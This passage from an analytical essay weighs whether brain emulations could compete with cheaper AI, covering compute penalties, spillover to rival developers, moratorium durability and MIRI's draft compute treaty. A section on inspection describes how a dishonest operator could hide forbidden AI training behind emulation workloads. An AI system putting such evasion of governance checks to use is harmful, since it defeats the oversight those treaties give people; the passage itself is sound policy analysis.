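These sacrifices show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work or withhold a product when it finds a specific problem, but they were small compared with a compute penalty. Under the lead-time formula, an eleven-day pause is equivalent to a compute penalty of 1.03 times if AI costs fall threefold a year, or 1.07 times if they fall tenfold. Customers waited at most two months for the next model, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.2 to 1.5 times. At the tenfold rate, a hundredfold penalty is equivalent to about 66 consecutive eleven-day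 pauses.

A pause also happens only once and ends on a roughly known date, so rivals have little time to exploit it, whereas the compute penalty lasts as long as the emulations work. OpenAI has accepted some lasting disadvantages too, since it says that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases and it no longer gives models in frontier training live internet access. Nobody has published an estimate of how large those disadvantages are, but the measures add precautions to a machine-learning system instead of replacing it with something far less efficient.

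The delays are therefore weak evidence about whether any company would choose emulations. They do suggest that a company might keep paying a modest extra cost, perhaps tens of per cent. We can only guess how it would react to an extra cost a hundred times larger, though its shareholders might object.

### Helping rivals for free

An emulation project might strengthen the competitors it was trying to outrun. The essay that calls emulation research net-harmful by default bases that conclusion on this danger, arguing that AI developers could use partial emulations long before anyone completed a whole one. It also argues that if the partial results aren't powerful enough to be worth taking, the project is still far from finished, and that a project large enough to succeed would be unlikely to keep its methods secret for years.

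Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology would make this worse, because the project would produce a more capable and less human system and show AI companies how to build one.

Rivals would benefit from brain research without carrying the penalty. If that research revealed a learning method that made AI ten times more efficient, a faithful emulation would need as much computing as before, because it would still have to update its synapses. The penalty would rise tenfold, and if progress is threefold each year, the project would need another 2.1 years of lead.

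The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes partly agrees. In a reply to the essay, he guessed that an unspecified brain emulation project would probably do net harm, but argued that some of the work involved would do good, especially mapping the wiring of a whole brain. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers would find most useful. Small laboratories can already study this algorithm in a small piece of tissue, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about it.

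Byrnes describes the parts of the brain that produce innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, of which researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. A wiring map could show which groups to study first. AI developers don't need to know how compassion works to build a powerful system, so this knowledge might help alignment much more than it helps capabilities.

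The essay's author replied that the argument concerned projects meant to produce a complete emulation, and was unsure what a wiring map alone would contribute to AI. The author wants above all to delay AGI and so considers almost any leak unacceptable, whereas Byrnes doubts that the world can delay it indefinitely and will accept a small risk of speeding it up in exchange for progress on alignment. If Byrnes is right about innate drives, though, the benefit might come from building something like them into a machine-learning system, in which case no developer would have to run an emulation or carry its compute penalty.

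The sceptical essay argues that the spillover would be small, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. It estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. This estimate seems plausible for the field at its present size, but it is less reassuring for a crash programme, which would have to be many times larger to have any chance of emulating a person in time.

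### Who might pay anyway?

A developer doesn't have to use emulations for everything. If it gives them a share q of its work and AI does the rest, its total computing is

1 − q + (q × P)

times what it would otherwise need. With a penalty of 100, moving 1% of the work to emulations doubles the bill. A developer willing to spend 10% more could move about 0.1%, and with a penalty of a million it could move only one part in ten million. This might still be enough for a few important decisions. It would not be enough for emulated people to do most of the research or read most of what the AI produced.

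A developer with a monopoly could carry a larger penalty. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity chooses complete safety, because the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to catch up. A company or alliance that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might be in that position for years. It would still have to turn down the profits and power it could gain by running AI on those chips, even after the danger no longer felt urgent to its managers.

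Governments are better placed to pay, because they fund many things that earn no revenue. Ten emulations would cost about $5 billion a year at November rental prices, or $13 billion if each needed 50,000 chips, and would occupy at most 1% of the AI hardware sold by the end of 2026. A large state could afford that indefinitely as a fixed expense, as it does a submarine fleet. A government that fears domination by a rival with better AI might use emulations as advisers, but it is unlikely to have them replace its AI in military planning or weapons research at a hundred times the computing cost.

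The last group that might pay is people who insist on a human. In Hanson's growth model, human wages can keep rising even when machines do almost everything else, if being served by a real person carries status. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) give the example of athletes, whose work is valuable because humans struggle to do it. Restrepo is more doubtful, and suggests that few patients would insist on a human therapist if a far more capable machine were always available.

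A large price difference would probably weaken that insistence. *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, a message in an old online debate, dismissed the idea that campaigners could persuade customers to prefer living workers at $50,000 a year over emulated ones at $500. If a hundredfold difference in price would overcome a preference for living people over emulations, a similar difference would probably overcome a preference for emulations over AI. Customers willing to pay that much more to avoid AI might not regard an emulation as a real person either, and a living professional would cost them far less. The remaining buyers would be those who want one particular person, such as a family that has lost someone or an institution that trusts the judgement of its dead founder. They might pay a great deal for a few hours, but selling those hours would not keep an AI developer competitive.

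## Could law or an international agreement protect emulations from cheaper AI?

Governments could help emulations compete by restricting the AI that undercuts them. The sceptical 2026 essay that supplied the chip estimates presents this as the most favourable case for emulation. In this scenario, countries recognise the danger and agree to a binding moratorium on developing more capable machine-learning systems, and researchers use the time to build emulations and put them to work. Whether that could succeed depends first on how long the moratorium would have to last.

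### When could an emulation arrive?

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation. This assumes that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, and then a mouse's in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The human emulation would cost tens of billions. Schons says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, which would put it as late as the 2090s.

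The first human emulation might not help an emulation-first strategy much. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human without any particular person's memories or character. A copy of someone whose judgement people already trust would take longer.

Schons doubts that AI would shorten the wait much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them involve handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. The sceptical essay's estimate is much shorter, at about a year with help from AI far more capable than people. It consists of 3–12 months to work out how neurons respond and change, 2–4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2–4 months to scan a human brain, which add up to 7–20 months if done one after another. But this schedule requires the kind of AI that a moratorium is supposed to prevent.

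The law's task also depends on which technology arrives first. If governments act before human-level AI exists, they only have to prevent a technology that nobody yet owns or depends on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the treaty banning blinding laser weapons as one precedent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors have a large quantity of hardware to look for.

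If human-level AI comes before emulation, governments would have to suppress a technology that businesses already rely on. Anyone with a copy of its weights could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt at that stage would have to control running dangerous systems as well as training them, which requires more invasive inspection. They also think governments couldn't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

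An early halt is therefore easier to enforce but might have to last for decades. A late one might need to last only a year or two, but emulations would still have to compete with cheaper AI unless the halt also removed AI already in use.

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) described how emulation might come first without any law. If computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion did not produce AGI, building still larger ones would probably be less cost-effective than hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. Koene expected to know within a few years whether this would happen. AI has kept improving quickly since, so it now looks less likely. Even if it did happen, it would not protect emulations for long, because Koene wanted emulation research partly as a source of ideas for AGI.

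### Would a halt last long enough?

The essay uses a simple model in which a moratorium has the same risk h of collapsing every month. If an emulation takes T months to build, then

probability that the halt lasts until the emulation is ready = e^(−hT).

If the risk of the halt ending is 1/12 a month, the halt lasts a year on average, and an emulation that takes a year to build has a 37% chance of arriving in time. The chance is the same whenever the halt's average life equals the build time (h = 1/T, where h is the risk and T is the build time). With Schons's dates, the halt would need to last much longer, because the late 2040s are about 22 years away, and a 20-year delay would make that 42 years.

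| Average life of the halt | Chance of lasting 1 year | 22 years | 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 years | 90% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 50 years | 98% | 64% | 43% |
| 100 years | 99% | 80% | 66% |

A 50% chance of lasting 22 years would require a risk of collapse of about 0.26% a month, 32 times lower than in the essay's example.

The essay uses this model to assess whether emulation research is worth funding now. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring an emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those 0.3 months, which has a probability of at most 0.9%; the essay uses 0.3%. It multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a moratorium in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of an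 existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. This gives a risk reduction of about three in a million.

These inputs are all guesses, and the result is small partly because the essay assumes that advanced AI completes most of the work in a year. Early research could matter much more if the halt came first. If the halt lasted 20 years on average and a large research programme cut the build time from 22 years to 17, the chance of an emulation arriving before the halt ended would rise from 33% to 43%.

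The model also covers only the time until the first emulation is ready, although the halt has to continue while emulations do their work. If building them took one year and their research took four more, a halt with an average life of ten years would have a 61% chance of lasting all five years, compared with 90% for the first year alone. With an average life of one year, the chance of lasting all five years would be less than 1%, compared with 37% for the first year alone.

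The risk of collapse is also likely to rise over time. A government that broke the agreement could move its chips from emulations to AI and, with a compute penalty of 100, get 100 times as much work from them. If researchers kept improving AI in secret, the penalty would grow, and so would the reward for defecting. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the risk of collapse stays at 2% a year, the agreement has a 64% chance of lasting 22 years. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by a tenth every year, the chance is under 25%.

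Treaties can last that long. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty has to meet a stricter standard, because a single superintelligence (AI much cleverer than people at every mental task) could be catastrophic wherever someone built it.

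Narrower agreements would provide much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A couple of years might be enough for the essay's fast schedule but is far too short for Schons's.

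### Would a cap on computing stop emulations too?

Most published drafts limit AI by the amount of computing it uses, because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold", a level of computing above which countries would not develop AI systems. Scher and colleagues' draft is much more detailed, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

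The draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. An emulation on 20,000 H100s would use 1,250 times that capacity, and one on 50,000 would use more than 3,000 times. One running copy of a leading AI model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, so many of the AI systems the rule is meant to restrain could avoid monitoring that would cover every emulation.

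However, the draft allows declared clusters, and its outright bans apply to training. It requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² floating-point operations and prohibits runs above 10²⁴. It also prohibits further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ operations. (These are total operations, not operations per second, or FLOP/s.) Whether the bans would cover an emulation depends on the definitions. The draft defines AI to include any computer system that performs tasks requiring thought or learns from experience, which an emulation does. It defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An emulation that learns constantly changes the strengths of its synapses, so a lawyer could argue that it is always training.

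On that reading, an emulation would reach the limits very quickly. The central estimate for an emulation with plasticity is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time to reach it, shown in the second column below. The third column counts only the operations that change synapses for long-term learning, about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a simple learning rule.

| Limit in the 2025 draft | Time to reach it, counting all operations | Counting only long-term learning |
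|---|---|---|
| 10²², monitoring required | 2.3 hours | 12 days |
| 10²³, ban on further training | 23 hours | 4 months |
| 10²⁴, ban on all training | 10 days | 3 years |

An emulated person could therefore become illegal after a day or after several years, depending on how officials counted. Turning off plasticity would avoid the problem but leave the emulation unable to form lasting memories.

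The draft also restricts some of the research that emulation needs, including the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making their components, so emulations might go years without cheaper memory. Its notes list connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, as a field that the treaty might later restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. That worry seems reasonable, since Salamon and later critics have also warned that emulation research could speed up brain-like AI.

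A treaty could include an exception for emulations. The draft already lets its governing body permit larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto an exception, and either might do so if it thought the other would gain more from emulated experts. An exception for ordinary emulations would not cover the plan to enhance one until it surpasses any human, because the draft bans superintelligence "by any means".

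### Could inspectors tell an emulation from AI training?

Inspectors could probably tell brain emulation from AI training if the site's operator weren't trying to disguise the work. AI training keeps a chip's tensor cores busy, while brain simulation leaves them almost idle. A simulated brain also sends huge numbers of tiny messages between chips, whereas AI training usually moves much larger blocks of data. Scher and colleagues list inspection methods that include measuring power, heat and network activity, which should show some of these differences.

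A dishonest operator is a harder problem, because the same chips could run an emulation or train an AI. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, 20,000 would take 14 hours, so an operator could pause the emulation and train a forbidden model overnight. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI is a challenge even without emulations.

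Some of the proposed checks would also be troubling when the program is a person. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to check that the operator had described it truthfully, which for an emulation would mean having a copy live through the same hours again. They could ask for a saved copy of a model in training, which for an emulation would be a person's entire mind, including any secrets. They might also be able to switch off chips remotely, which would stop any emulation running on them.

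The draft allows inspectors to limit how chips operate, and some limits would suit emulation better than others. Slowing the links between chips would hinder both AI training and emulation, which has to deliver spikes on time. Blocking 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic would slow AI but hardly affect an emulation, which mostly needs more precise numbers.

A machine built for emulation, with plenty of ordinary memory and no tensor cores, would be safer still. The draft measures clusters by their arithmetic speed, so a machine just fast enough for one emulation would count as roughly 1,200 to 2,400 H100-equivalents, depending on its precision, instead of 20,000. Even if AI training could use half that speed, a training run would take nearly three weeks to reach the 10²⁴ limit, giving inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing. But nobody has built such a machine, and the treaty's officials would first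 have to decide that designing one was not forbidden chip research.

Emulated researchers would also make a ban on AI research harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce such a ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so officials could interview them and track where they work. But an operator could copy an emulated AI researcher overnight and keep all the copies on a sealed network. Governments would have to inspect what the emulations were working on as well as their chip use.

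### What was on offer in late 2026

The proposals of late 2026 are much weaker than MIRI's draft. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A faithful emulation without enhancements would fall within any such limit, but so would AI that matched human ability at a tiny fraction of the cost, so the proposal would not protect emulations from their main competitor.

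OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing the limits on a shared measure, perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But he pointed out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit based on perplexity could push companies to put more effort into that stage.

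Perplexity is an even worse measure of capability for emulations, which aren't trained on text and might predict it poorly. If so, a limit on perplexity would allow emulations, but it would also allow an enhanced emulation far more capable than any person.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles that include outside evaluators working inside AI companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A law like that might accidentally give companies a reason to pay for emulations if it limited AI research done by machines but counted emulated researchers as people. Safety advocates would probably object, because emulated researchers could also speed up AI development.

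### What could people do with the time?

Supporters of a halt can reasonably argue that one is still possible, even though none exists in 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet but argue that enforcement is practical. One company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Data centres with 100,000 AI chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect most violations by outsiders.

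A successful halt would also improve emulation's prospects. The compute penalty has been growing mainly because AI algorithms improve about threefold a year. If a treaty stopped research on those algorithms, the penalty would stop growing, and engineers working on emulation could reduce it. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had a record of success over many years. They consider it too risky to rely on more advanced AI for alignment research. Emulated people could expand that research instead, if they kept their human motives.

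But MIRI's draft deliberately preserves access to existing AI systems, and even under the halt, emulations would cost tens of thousands of times more than AI agents for some long tasks. The halt would protect emulations only from better AI, in work that existing AI can't do.

Living people can do that work too, with help from current AI. Ten emulations would cost about $5 billion a year at November 2026 rents and would do as much thinking as 30 to 50 people, depending on how fast they ran. The same money would pay for 12,500 professionals at $200 an hour, and they could start immediately.

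Speed might still justify the cost if each step of the research depended on the one before, since adding people can't always shorten such work. Suppose the problem takes living researchers 40 years, and emulations that think five times faster become available after 22. They could finish the remaining 18 years of work in less than four, so the whole project would take about 26 years. If the halt lasted 50 years on average, its chance of lasting until the work was done would rise from 45% to 60%. But if living people could solve the problem in 20 years, the emulations would arrive too late to help.

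The benefit also depends on how long the halt seems likely to last. Emulations probably won't be ready in time if it seems likely to collapse within a few years. If it seems likely to last for a century, living researchers can spend 40 years on the problem at much lower cost.
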